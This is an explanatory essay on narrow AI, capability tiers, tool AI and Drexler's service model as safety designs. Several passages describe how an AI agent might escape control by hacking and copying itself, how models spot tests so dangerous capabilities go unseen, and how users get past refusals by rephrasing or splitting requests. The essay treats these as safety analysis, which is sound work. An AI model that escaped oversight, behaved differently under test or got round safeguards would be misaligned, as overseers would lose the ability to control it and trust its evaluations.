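# Narrow AI systems and human-controlled capability tiers as a safety design

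## The design and the ideas it rests on

Capability limits, one of the older ideas in AI safety, are meant to keep dangerous abilities out of systems that do not need them and away from people who should not have them. Much other safety work tries instead to make a powerful system behave well. A capability here is a kind of task that a system can perform, whether or not it normally does so. In this design, developers build single-purpose systems where they can, test whether anyone could turn a system to dangerous ends, and sort capabilities into tiers that people switch on or off.

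A model that has learned a good deal of virology might be used by a vaccine researcher studying how a virus changes over time, a student preparing for an exam, and someone who wants to start an outbreak. The researcher and the attacker may ask exactly the same question, because some of the knowledge behind a vaccine would also help with a weapon. This makes virology a dual-use capability, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends.

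*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel et al., 2026) gives advanced virology research as an example of a capability a developer might want to restrict, though its experiments used harmless substitutes such as writing Spanish. The paper describes two usual remedies. The developer can suppress the capability before release, but then researchers lose it because a few other people might misuse it. Or the developer can keep the model on its own servers and give chosen users a fuller version, but then nobody can download the model and run it privately.

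A developer of single-purpose systems would not serve all three people with one model. The student would get a tutor trained on coursework, and the researcher would get a program that does little besides predict protein structures. The attacker could open an account with the tutor, but it would lack the knowledge he wanted. He might still get hold of the researcher's program and try to use it in an attack.

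Tests against repurposing address that possibility. Repurposing means using a system for a purpose its makers did not intend, whether through instructions, further training, added tools or combination with other systems. Before release, testers try these methods themselves, as an attacker would. The developer can use the results to check whether the tutor's knowledge is as limited as she believes and whether the protein program is safe to release, though the tests alone do not stop anyone from repurposing a system.

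Suppose she has built the general model anyway, because customers want one assistant rather than a dozen. She can use a capability gate, which is any mechanism that lets people switch a capability on or off for a given deployment. The student gets a basic tier without advanced virology. The researcher gets a tier that includes it, once someone has checked who she is and what she is working on. The attacker gets the same tier as the student, unless he lies his way through the check, steals the researcher's login or finds a way around the gate.

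Single-purpose systems avoid generality, tests measure how dangerous it is, and tiers gate access to it. These parts depend on one another, because a company cannot gate a capability that its testers never found, and nobody knows whether a gate holds until testers have attacked it. Narrow systems and gates are also partly substitutes. There would be little reason to accept the inconvenience of narrow systems if gates held perfectly, and no need for gates if narrow systems could do everything people want from AI.

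### How a general-purpose model is made

Developers do not choose a general-purpose model's capabilities one at a time, which makes all of this harder. The model learns from broad data and can do many tasks that they did not specifically build it for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of such a model into six stages, and developers can address dangerous capabilities at most of them.

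Developers begin by collecting and cleaning data, much of it from the internet. Data filtering happens at this stage. Developers leave out material on a dangerous subject so that the model is never trained on it.

Pre-training comes next. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. During training, the model receives some data and has to predict other data from it, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). For a language model, this usually means predicting the next piece of a text. When the prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that similar predictions improve slightly. The process runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised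 chips. The result is a "base model" with wide background knowledge and no particular job.

Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on a smaller dataset. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this stage to teaching a student through practice and feedback. A developer might continue the training on radiological images, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can verify and penalises the rest. Chatbots learn to decline certain requests at this stage. Developers can also attempt unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses a capability.

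At the fourth stage, developers combine the model with other software to make a system. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other components. A system may also include a filter that blocks dangerous requests or answers, but the model itself keeps the dangerous capability.

A company can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let users send requests through an interface, so that it can monitor how they use the model, change what each of them may do, or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. It cannot recall an open-weight model, and users can run the model where nobody monitors it. They can also remove the safeguards more easily, and a filter on the company's server does not cover downloaded copies. The last stage, monitoring and updating, therefore differs greatly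 between the two kinds of release.

Keeping a model's weights closed does not completely contain its capabilities. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading models, and distillation can also spread advanced capabilities from closed models. Anyone allowed to query a restricted tier may therefore be able to copy some of its capabilities.

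A model can learn virology without anyone deciding that it should, because it is trained to predict texts on all kinds of subjects. Learning virology makes it better at predicting virology papers, and learning to code makes it better at predicting computer programs. The same training run adjusts one set of weights for every subject, and what the model learns in one field can help in another. So the model has no separate virology part that an engineer could remove, and developers discover much of what it can do only by trying it. New capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and researchers still understand the inner workings of models poorly.

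The same process also explains why companies have a commercial incentive to build general systems. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and for that money the company gets a single system with the skills of a tutor, a programmer and a virologist.

### Misuse and loss of control

The virology case is an example of misuse, in which the model does what its user asks and the danger comes from the user. There is fairly strong evidence that developers take misuse seriously. In 2025 several of them released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. It is less clear how far this help would get a novice, who would still need materials, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the strength of that barrier as difficult to assess.

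Loss of control is a different harm, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The worry is mostly about AI agents, which are models given tools such as a browser and a memory so they can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. On evidence published before December 2025, the report's experts judged that systems of the time lacked the capabilities for such a scenario but were improving in relevant areas. In May 2026, more than 100 participants in a scientific meeting in Singapore were more worried by the early signs, and described AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical problem for safety testing.

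A safeguard against misuse may do nothing about loss of control, and vice versa. Checking the vaccine researcher's identity keeps the attacker out, but it does not stop an agent she has legitimately started from doing things she never asked for. The capabilities of concern also differ. Virology matters most for misuse, while the ability to operate for long periods without supervision matters most for loss of control. Some capabilities matter for both, such as the ability to break into computers, which is useful to a criminal and could also help an agent escape its confinement.

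Testing also differs, because a tester looking for misuse plays a human attacker, while one looking for loss of control has to consider how the system itself might act. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous capability may not show up before release. Narrow systems have an advantage here because neither an attacker nor the system can use a capability the system lacks, as long as nobody restores it.

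### Limiting abilities and shaping goals

The developer can stop the model from helping the attacker in two ways. She can train it to refuse his requests, which leaves the virology knowledge in the weights and relies on the model's behaviour, or she can ensure that the model he reaches is unable to do the work. The EA Forum's *Capability control method*, a short reference entry, distinguishes between restricting an AI's capabilities and restricting its motivations.

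"Wants" is a loose word for a machine. The second approach is usually called alignment. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), an international list of research priorities, defines alignment as making AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values, with a current emphasis on behaviour.

Limiting abilities is attractive because it does not require anyone to know what goals a system has, or whether it has any, and does not depend on the model refusing every harmful request. Users can still sometimes get harmful answers out of current systems by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, but neither trick works on a model that lacks the knowledge. The limits also block useful work, since a model that cannot help an attacker with virology cannot help a researcher with it either. This is why the design needs tiers. The remaining abilities still have to be used well, so limits reduce the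 need for alignment but do not remove it.

Filters fall somewhere between the two. The model behind a filter can still do the task, but the product cannot unless someone gets past the filter. For an open-weight release, only the model's own capabilities matter, because the user decides what to build around it.

### From Bostrom to the Singapore reports

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), under the names "capability control" and "motivation selection". He was asking how a developer could still get an AI to carry out her wishes once it had become far more capable than any human.

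*Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises Bostrom's methods of capability control. Boxing reduces the system's contact with the outside world. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. Stunting limits its faculties or the information it receives. Tripwires are hidden tests that trigger a shutdown if the system goes past a set limit. Stunting is close to the idea of a narrow system, and tripwires to today's capability tests. The list has no equivalent to tiers for different users, because Bostrom was worried about the system itself rather than the people using it.

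He was cautious about how much these methods could achieve. A stunted system may be too weak to be useful or still strong enough to be dangerous, and a very capable one may infer a great deal from little information. According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), either kind of control has to be in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be impossible to constrain.

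The reading group's organiser also objected that boxing, stunting and tripwires mostly just delay the problem, because someone less careful will build an unrestricted system that overtakes the restricted one. But the organiser thought this might be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI could be nearly as useful as one that shared its owner's goals, or could at least help people reach a more stable situation. The objection also applies to misuse, since restricting access to one company's virology model protects much less once a competitor publishes the weights of a similar one.

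In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler tried to work out how to use the time that could be bought. He assumed that AI can improve AI, that nobody can read its workings, that people are bound to use it, and that no full solution to the control problem exists.

He proposed separating the ability to learn from knowledge. An AI system would first rewrite another into the most compact program that could still learn in general, with compactness measured by minimum description length (MDL). Facts about the world take up space and can be taught later, so the compression would tend to drop them. People would then teach each copy of this nearly empty learner one specialty and record what it was taught, a practice he called "knowledge metering". Restarting a copy from a saved state after each task would stop it from accumulating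 information. One of his examples was a system that designs hypersonic aircraft and has learned nothing about language or politics.

Companies have since built general-purpose models in nearly the reverse order, giving them broad knowledge first and specialising them afterwards. Drexler also saw two weaknesses that the design still has. It can be very hard to judge what a system will infer from the facts it does receive, and people can combine safe components into a risky whole. He later broadened the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes advanced AI as many services that perform tasks.

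The idea reached a much wider group of researchers in April 2025, when more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore. A planning committee that included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark had drafted the *Singapore Consensus*, which lists research into avoiding hazardous capabilities by limiting systems' autonomy, generality or intelligence. The list shows that the participants thought this research was worth doing, but it does not establish that the methods work.

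The second meeting, in May 2026, kept the heading but changed some of its content. Limiting autonomy had meant training systems that lack agency, but now it mainly meant sandboxing, which restricts what an agent can affect. On generality, participants focused on unlearning, which they thought could make models safer with some loss of useful knowledge, but which remained hard to make robust. On intelligence, they recommended matching a system's power to the difficulty and danger of its task. They also acknowledged that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always reliable or competitive in practice. Both meetings dealt mainly with general-purpose AI, so participants mostly endorsed research into restricting general systems and gave much less attention to building narrow ones from the start, as Drexler had proposed.

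## What makes an AI system narrow

Drexler's imagined aircraft designer was narrow because it had learned nothing about language or politics. A supermarket could also call the recipe assistant in its app narrow, even if the assistant runs on a general-purpose model that can explain virology. An engineer could call an assistant narrow because it can read one calendar and access nothing else on the company's network.

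Narrow ability, narrow purpose and narrow action are different properties. Ability is what the system can do, purpose is what its maker sells or licenses it for, and action is what it may affect without a person's involvement.

A system can be narrow in one of these ways without being narrow in the other two. A face-recognition program can only match faces, but its maker may sell it for any use, and a buyer may connect it to doors, bank accounts and police alarms without having a person check its matches. The recipe assistant has a single purpose, but its model has wide abilities, and the supermarket might also give it a web browser and the customer's payment card. A chatbot that answers any customer on any subject is broad in both ability and purpose, but it can only display text.

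Purpose is the easiest of these to narrow, since a company only has to rewrite its terms of use or the model's instructions, but this doesn't change the model itself. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is mainly about policing, describes general-purpose AI as having no defined operational scope, because the model will attempt any task that someone can put into ordinary language. Narrow tools used to be so expensive that only organisations with money and a clearly defined problem built them, which limited what people used AI for. General models have largely removed that limit.

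Under the EU's AI Act, a model is general-purpose if it can competently do many different kinds of task, whatever its intended purpose and however its maker brings it to market. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) similarly treats a general-purpose model as general-purpose even after someone has fine-tuned it to make one kind of prediction. The definitions in many other legal texts are vaguer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that they mostly describe what a model produces, and few capture how general it is. The defined term was "generative AI" in 27 of them and "general-purpose AI" in only eight. A rule about models that generate content applies equally to a simple image generator and a broad assistant.

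How narrowly an AI system can act depends on the tools and connections around its model. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) separates tools that give an agent access to a constrained environment, such as one software platform, from tools like web browsers that give it access to an unconstrained one. The paper calls the constrained tools "narrow-purpose", though the distinction depends on what the agent can reach, not the purpose it is sold for. A language model sorted the tools, and six experts each labelled 100 tool servers as a check. Agreement was 72%, which is only fair after correcting for chance, so the line is hard to draw even with examples at hand.

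AI systems vary in how general their abilities are, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a disagreement about how many levels to distinguish. Morris and colleagues used two. They classed protein structure prediction and image generation as narrow, and systems that can do things like learn new skills as general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to the two-way split and proposed five levels, based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. The top level is an agent that can do every cognitive task humans can. Five levels describe real systems better than two, but anyone who wants to treat narrow systems differently still has to choose a cut-off.

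*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) defines a system as narrow if people have to tune it for new tasks, however many tasks that covers. By this definition, most of today's large models are narrow. The paper drops breadth as a criterion, pointing out that the idea of a domain means very little if "language" counts as a single domain. Its definition may be useful for thinking about how independently a system learns, but it is a poor guide to misuse, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon can get it from a broad model whether or not people tuned it.

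### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) treats generality as one of three properties that become dangerous when combined. FLI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, uses AGI to mean "autonomous general intelligence" rather than the usual "artificial general intelligence".

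A system has strong autonomy if it can perform many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. FLI's examples are self-driving cars, robots and financial trading bots. GPT-4 and image classifiers do not qualify.

A system has strong generality if it can be applied widely, can perform tasks it was not specifically trained for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 has strong generality, but self-driving cars, image generators and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program that predicts protein shapes, do not.

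A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model has to do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 meet this standard, while GPT-4 and Siri do not.

FLI then assigns each system a risk tier equal to the number of these properties it has, with stricter legal requirements for higher tiers. AlphaFold is in Tier 1 because it is better than any human at its task but neither autonomous nor general. GPT-3 is also in Tier 1 because it could attempt many kinds of tasks but was inaccurate and reasoned poorly. The o3 model is general and intelligent, which puts it in Tier 2, and a system with all three properties would be in Tier 3. A fourth tier depends only on computing power and covers any system that uses more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations in training or 10<sup>20</sup> per second when running.

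The count is simple to apply, but it gives each property the same weight and ignores what the intelligence is for. A program that matched experts at designing poisons would score the same as AlphaFold. Deciding which systems are "general" also takes a lot of judgement. FLI counts MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play several kinds of game, as strongly general, but does not count an image generator that can draw almost anything as strongly general.

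In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) uses the same three properties to argue that governments should stop companies from building systems with all three at a high level, a combination he calls the "triple intersection". In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he describes systems with only one of the properties as the least problematic. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is highly capable. Systems with two of the properties have more uses but are riskier.

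Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy is slightly wider than FLI's, because it includes systems that someone can easily make autonomous. The difference matters for a chatbot that only answers questions but that a user could later connect to tools. He also concedes that the properties are hard to separate, because pushing any of them very far tends to raise the others. It may be especially hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

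Aguirre also connects narrowness with predictability. A strong chess program may make a move that no human could have predicted, but its scope is predictable because it generally does nothing except play chess. Even the scope of a general-purpose model can surprise its developers, because training on text produces abilities that nobody planned. He therefore rejects the argument that language models are narrow because they only predict words. Predictable scope is probably the most useful feature of a narrow system for testers, because it gives them some idea of where they can stop testing.

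### What counts as tool AI

Aguirre calls the systems he would allow "tool AI", and they need not be narrow. His definition includes combinations of narrow AI with general-purpose AI at a human-competitive level, provided that people have guaranteed control over them. He does not claim that tools are always safe. He compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger to make the point that a tool can hurt people without being dangerous by nature.

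The term "tool AI" is older than his essay and originally meant something different. LessWrong's *Tool AI* credits it to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who was criticising the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation. In his 2012 argument, reproduced in the post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, both a tool and an agent begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it with its likely consequences and the alternatives, and leaves the decision to a person. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver can ignore.

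Karnofsky's distinction is about action, and he thought that even a general intelligence could run as a tool. He argued that calculation and execution are separable steps, so programmers could write the first and leave out the second. Several readers objected that other people could and would add the execution back. One gave the examples of self-driving cars and high-frequency trading, where waiting for human approval would make a system too slow. Karnofsky expected some of this too, but thought the right response was security against people who launch unsafe agents.

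A system that only gives advice can also do damage, even if nobody adds anything to it. YouTube's recommendation algorithm only suggests videos, and the user decides whether to watch. *Thinking of tool AIs* uses this example to argue that current ideas of a tool are too weak. It starts from Drexler's description of AI services, which deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. It then imagines a YouTube that switches to random suggestions after a user has watched for too long. This would limit the hours people lose but would still leave them in echo chambers. An idealised safe tool should therefore also have no negative side effects.

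The author does not offer this as a definition of a tool, and it would be a very demanding one. Google Maps meets the standard only if we ignore crashes caused by drivers looking at the map. Game-playing programs such as Deep Blue and AlphaZero also roughly meet it, although AlphaZero might be slightly addictive for people who enjoy winning.

Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI, defined tool AI much more permissively in his October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, as AI "that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". He includes self-driving cars and today's military AI. AGI fails this definition only because nobody yet knows how to control it, so a company that solved this problem could sell AGI as a tool. The FLI scheme adds that people must be able to control a tool with a level of assurance that matches its risk tier, which for Tier 3 means a mathematical proof.

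This definition makes "tool AI is controllable" true by definition, because a system that slips out of its owner's control was never a tool. If "safe" just means "under control", as it seems to for Tegmark, then "tool AI is safe" is also true by definition, and it gives no reason to think that any particular system is safe.

One reader of the essay raised a related complaint, asking Tegmark about the many arguments that tool AI is not really safer. Tegmark replied that he had deliberately defined tool AI as controllable. A system without a quantitative guarantee of control would fail the safety standards, and regulators would prohibit its release. Companies would bear the burden of proof, as they do in aviation and pharmaceuticals. The reader answered that most people who hear "tool" think of something like a hammer, which does nothing on its own, whereas Tegmark's definition would include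 independent agents. He thought the proposal amounted to "build AI safely" without enough detail to act on.

Tegmark's reply works as a proposed licensing rule, because a regulator can refuse a licence to any system that lacks the guarantee. But it doesn't answer the reader's question of whether any very capable system could get one. An owner's control over a system also doesn't make it safe for everyone else. Tegmark accepted this in the same exchange, citing plastic explosives as a controllable tool that still needs rules about who can use it.

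### Six hard cases

The table applies the definitions to six systems. The writers classified some of these themselves, mainly the chess program, AlphaFold and the self-driving car. The other entries are inferences from the definitions.

| System | Narrow in ability? | FLI's count | Only advises? | No negative side effects? | Controllable to the required level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Yes | 1 | Yes, if a person makes the moves | Roughly | Yes |
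| AlphaFold | Yes, though a broader version might not be | 1 | Yes | Roughly | Yes |
| Self-driving car | On paper | 1, or 2 if it matches expert drivers | No | No | Yes, for Tegmark |
| General model told to discuss only cooking | No | 1 or 2, depending on the model | Yes | Only while the instruction holds | Only with evidence that it holds |
| System superhuman at hacking and nothing else | Yes | 1, or 2 if it acts alone | Only if a person carries out the attack | No, unless intended harm is left out | Possibly |
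| Narrow systems under one scheduler | Each part yes, the whole no | Up to 3 | Depends on the scheduler | Depends on the combination | Only with a guarantee for the whole |

A chess engine is the easiest case to classify as narrow. Karnofsky named one, Rybka, as an example of software that people can run as a tool. An engine that plays its own moves online is technically an agent, but it can affect only the game.

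AlphaFold is harder to classify if one considers what people could adapt it to do. FLI and Aguirre both treat it as narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, counts models that predict structures for diverse classes of molecules as general-purpose, because people can adapt them to a variety of tasks. A structure predictor that handled many kinds of molecule could therefore be narrow for FLI and general-purpose under the report's definition. AlphaFold only advises, since it gives a researcher a predicted structure and takes no further action. It has few side effects of its own, leaving aside what people later do with the structures. Tegmark clearly counts it as a tool and cites the Nobel Prize for this kind of work.

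The definitions disagree most about self-driving cars. Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model of a tool because it does not drive the user anywhere, so by his definition a self-driving car is an agent. Tegmark, however, lists autonomous driving among the benefits of tool AI. FLI considers the car autonomous but not general. The car fails the side-effects test because it can injure people. Even its narrowness is doubtful, because a narrow task may need a broad ability. Aguirre notes that a fairly small system can drive fairly reliably, but that driving safely enough takes extensive knowledge of the world.

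The cooking assistant is narrow only in purpose. A user who gets it to ignore its instruction has access to the full model. FLI would call it strongly general whatever its instructions, and would put it in Tier 1 if the model were like GPT-4 or Tier 2 if it were like o3. It is a tool in Karnofsky's sense because it only displays text, but so is the same model when it explains how to make a weapon. Under FLI's version of tool AI, the developer would need evidence that the restriction holds, and the instruction by itself is not evidence. She could make the assistant narrow in ability by training a model that knew about food and very little else.

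A system that is superhuman at hacking and nothing else is narrow in ability and obviously dangerous. If it only finds flaws and a person carries out each attack, it scores the same as AlphaFold on FLI's count and is a tool by Karnofsky's definition. If it carries out attacks on its own, it becomes an agent and moves up to Tier 2. The side-effects test works oddly here because the attacker intends the damage to the victim. Tegmark's definition could also admit the system, like the plastic explosives, if its owner had it firmly under control.

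In the last case, a scheduler splits a user's request among narrow components, such as a protein predictor, a coding program and a route planner. Every part is narrow, but the user has something close to a general system. Aguirre favours arrangements like this, partly because people can monitor how the components work together, and he cites Drexler's services as a source of the idea. In his version, only the whole is both highly general and highly capable, and it stays under strict human control. Without that control, the whole could have all three of FLI's properties even though no part did. The result of Karnofsky's test depends on whether the scheduler shows the user a plan or carries it out. Checking each part separately is not enough to assess side effects or control, because harmless parts can combine to do harm. The scheduler may also be less narrow than it looks, since it has to interpret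 any request well enough to choose the right parts.

### Narrowness of ability

From here on, a narrow system is one whose abilities, not just its instructions, are limited to one domain or task. This applies to the whole system a user can reach, including its tools and connections. By this definition, the hacking system is narrow, but the cooking assistant and the scheduled set of programs are not. The definition suits a design that relies on missing abilities for protection.

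The definition does not cover how good a system is within its domain, how much harm is possible in that domain, who has access to the system, or what it may do without anyone's approval. A narrow trading bot, for example, can still lose its owner's money overnight. The definition also describes the system only as it stands, and someone may later train it to do more.

The limits of a domain can be unclear. Biology lacks the clear boundaries of chess, so a developer who wants to build a narrow model for biologists has to decide whether to include virology.

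## The argument that narrow systems are safer and sufficient

A developer who leaves virology out of her biology model loses some customers and avoids some danger. Several researchers want the whole field to make a similar trade, on a much larger scale, by building narrow systems or controllable tools instead of general agents. Their case rests on five premises:

1. Escaping human control takes a breadth of skills that narrow systems lack.
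2. Narrow systems are easier to understand and verify than general ones.
3. Narrow systems can deliver most of the benefits people hope to get from general ones.
4. Combining narrow systems does not bring the danger back.
5. Developers and states would accept the restriction.

The writers who come closest to this argument defend only part of it. Aguirre and Tegmark defend tool AI, which can be quite general, and Yoshua Bengio's group prefers a general system that takes no actions. Some of their evidence therefore supports limits on what a system is allowed to do more than limits on its capabilities.

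### Breadth and escape

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a rogue AI would need to make long plans, acquire resources, gain influence through manipulation, bribery and hacking, and finally disempower people, perhaps with an engineered pathogen. A program that predicts protein structures or finds cancer in medical images can be much better than any human at its task and still lack the general knowledge to do any of this.

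The paper divides agency into three "pillars": affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a drive towards some outcomes rather than others) and intelligence (knowledge and the ability to reason with it). A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. The paper claims that a system needs all three pillars to pose a serious danger of escape, so removing any one would remove most of the risk. A narrow system is weak in intelligence because it knows little beyond its task.

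In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reaches a similar view by a different argument. He describes the dangerous kind of system as one that plans using a model of the world that covers what it could achieve by gaining power over people. AlphaGo makes plans, but its model covers only the Go board. Even a system that understands its situation seems much less dangerous to him if it is skilled at one kind of research but lacks skills in hacking, persuasion, investing and military strategy, and it could be about as useful for curing cancer as one that had them.

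One objection is that a single skill may be enough to make a system dangerous. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* points out that an expert who wants to make a new biological weapon needs only a model with powerful biological capabilities. The same goes for large cyberattacks and for helping a novice build a dirty bomb. AI has progressed unevenly, with models far better than humans at some tasks and much worse at others. If that continues, the first society-wide dangers may come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre elsewhere.

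A system's breadth matters little in these cases because the attacker already has the plan, the money and the motive, and lacks only the expertise. Aguirre makes a related point about tool AI. A rich person with bad intentions could in theory hire a team of chemists today, but he would have to find them and persuade them to commit an obvious crime. If a capable model did whatever he asked, he would not need them. Even a model built for a harmless purpose may be easy to adapt to a dangerous one, as researchers found when they used a drug-design model to generate toxic molecules.

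Transformer probably concedes too much in granting that loss of control depends on AGI, a claim that would leave the first premise intact. Carlsmith gives the example of a system highly skilled at breaking into computers and copying itself. It could spread so widely that its owner could no longer switch it off, even if it had no prospect of taking over the world. The premise is easier to defend if it covers only narrow systems whose domain includes no skills useful for escape.

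Bengio and colleagues suggest that a safe general system could write training examples in one chosen domain, and that developers could then train a narrow system on them. If the domain left out things like persuasion and hacking, they think there would be strong assurance that the narrow system could not escape by itself. But a narrow agent might still cooperate with others or find a way to build a more capable version of itself, so they consider the safest AI to be one that is not an agent at all.

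### Understanding and verification

Testers have less to check in a narrow system. Drexler argues that stable products built for specific purposes lend themselves to extensive testing before release. A translation program turns text in one language into text in another, so testers know what kind of input to try and what a good result looks like. They can't know this in advance for an assistant that people may ask to do anything.

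Aguirre wants more than testing. When a system acts on its own, he thinks its maker should state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that number, as engineers do when they publish a machine's expected time between failures. The most ambitious version is a mathematical proof that the program has a specified property, such as that a person can always shut it down. Researchers including Tegmark and Bengio have explored this idea. Programmers can already prove simple properties of quite short programs, and Aguirre hopes that AI will extend this to much larger ones.

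A narrow neural network can be just as opaque inside as a general one. Drexler accepts this and relies on what engineers can control from outside, such as how they develop a component, how much computing power it gets, which channels it can communicate through and whether it can change after release. These controls would also help with a general model, but they are easier to set tightly when a system has one job.

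A safety proof is also useful only if the statement it proves captures what safety requires. Bengio and colleagues argue that nobody can write out every unacceptable behaviour, because the list would be impossibly long. They compare AI with aviation, where the standard for catastrophic failure is less than one in a billion flight hours, and judge that AI researchers are very far from measuring risk so precisely. Narrower tasks are easier to specify. A programmer can state all the rules of chess, for example, but cannot fully define good medical advice.

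Narrowness can also create faults. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a model trained only on records of human experts may behave bizarrely as soon as it leaves routine conditions. Experts avoid the most catastrophic mistakes, so the records contain few examples of how to recover from one. Aguirre concedes that very narrow systems may have weaknesses that people can exploit, but notes that many designs fall between totally narrow and fully general.

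Brittleness of this kind leads to accidents rather than escapes, and testers have a fair chance of finding the faults if the range of inputs is small. But even a narrow task such as driving a car can have an enormous range of inputs, because almost anything can turn up on a road. The second premise is therefore convincing for closed tasks, such as predicting a protein's shape, but much weaker for tasks in the open world.

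### The benefits without the generality

Aguirre thinks that people would lose surprisingly little by giving up AGI. Some of the most capable systems are already narrow, including programs that recognise speech, generate images or make scientific predictions. He argues that physics and medicine have plenty of talented people, so it makes more sense to give them powerful tools than to build artificial physicists and doctors. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this a real drawback.

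He also argues that if some great benefit requires AGI, people can wait until someone can build it safely. Almost everyone will still get the benefit later, while a disaster caused by hurrying might be permanent. This is a good argument for delay if the risk is large, but people who are dying of a disease now would miss the benefit.

Aguirre's tools include systems with general abilities at a human level, so his optimism is not limited to narrow systems. Carlsmith compares specialised and general systems more directly. The torch and camera in an iPhone are worse than the best separate ones, and human economies also reward specialisation. But people carry the phone because one device is easier to carry and store than several. A factory owner would rather not buy new robots each time she changes her product, and an executive would rather have one assistant than separate ones for email, scheduling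 and travel.

Some jobs may also offer too little data to train a narrow system. Carlsmith's examples are designing a good railway system and being an effective chief executive. Developers may get better results by training a general system on plentiful data and then fine-tuning it, as they did when they adapted GPT-3 for coding.

Bengio and colleagues favour limits, but they give perhaps the most serious reason to doubt that narrow systems are sufficient. Leading systems are generalists partly because learning many subjects makes a model better at each, as it can reason by analogy between them. A developer who removes everything except biology from a model may therefore make it worse at biology. Experiments on building narrow models provide direct evidence of how much ability the model would lose.

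### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler tries to keep the benefits of generality without concentrating them in one system. His 2019 model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), starts from products that companies were already selling, such as translation, image recognition and internet search. Each is a bounded service, and he argues that a large enough collection of them could do everything people expect from a superintelligent agent.

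The first step is to combine services. Engineers can divide a complicated job into parts, assign a service to each part and use other services to coordinate them. Drexler sees the same structure in a self-driving car, where separate components provide perception, planning and guidance to one another.

A fixed collection of services would leave some tasks uncovered, so he includes the service of developing new services. Suppose a water company wants to predict which pipes will burst, and no existing service does this. One service interprets the company's request and asks about anything unclear. Others suggest designs, build a predictor and test it. After release, further services monitor the predictor, collect complaints and prepare upgrades. The company receives a program that predicts burst pipes and contains none of the services that built it. The collection is general because it can keep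 adding services for new tasks, even though no single service can do everything.

Narrow systems could also speed up AI research. Drexler reasons that if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can gradually automate AI research, which consists of human tasks. In his model, separate tools for designing chips, improving training methods and searching for better network designs contribute to better technology. None of these tools needs to be good at everything or to modify itself, whereas earlier writers had usually imagined one program rewriting itself until it became vastly intelligent.

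Drexler argues that nobody would have much reason to build a unified agent, though he does not deny that someone could. The development services could already produce any new service that a self-improving agent might offer, and the agent would be harder to build and less stable. Keeping development separate from use also has practical advantages. For example, a central developer can learn from the millions of miles a fleet of cars drives each day, which no individual car could do, and then send each car a tested update.

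Drexler also argues that great intelligence need not come with a desire for power. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and Drexler points out that this includes small goals. A system that translates one page has no use for more computing power next year, and trying to acquire it would make the system worse at translating. Training a system hard for quality and efficiency should therefore keep its effort on the task.

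People would still make the most important decisions. Drexler expects competition to push companies and armies to automate fast tactical choices, such as trades or defensive manoeuvres. Strategic decisions have higher stakes but are less urgent, so leaders have time to judge the advice they get. They could use an excellent planning service without giving it authority to carry out the plan.

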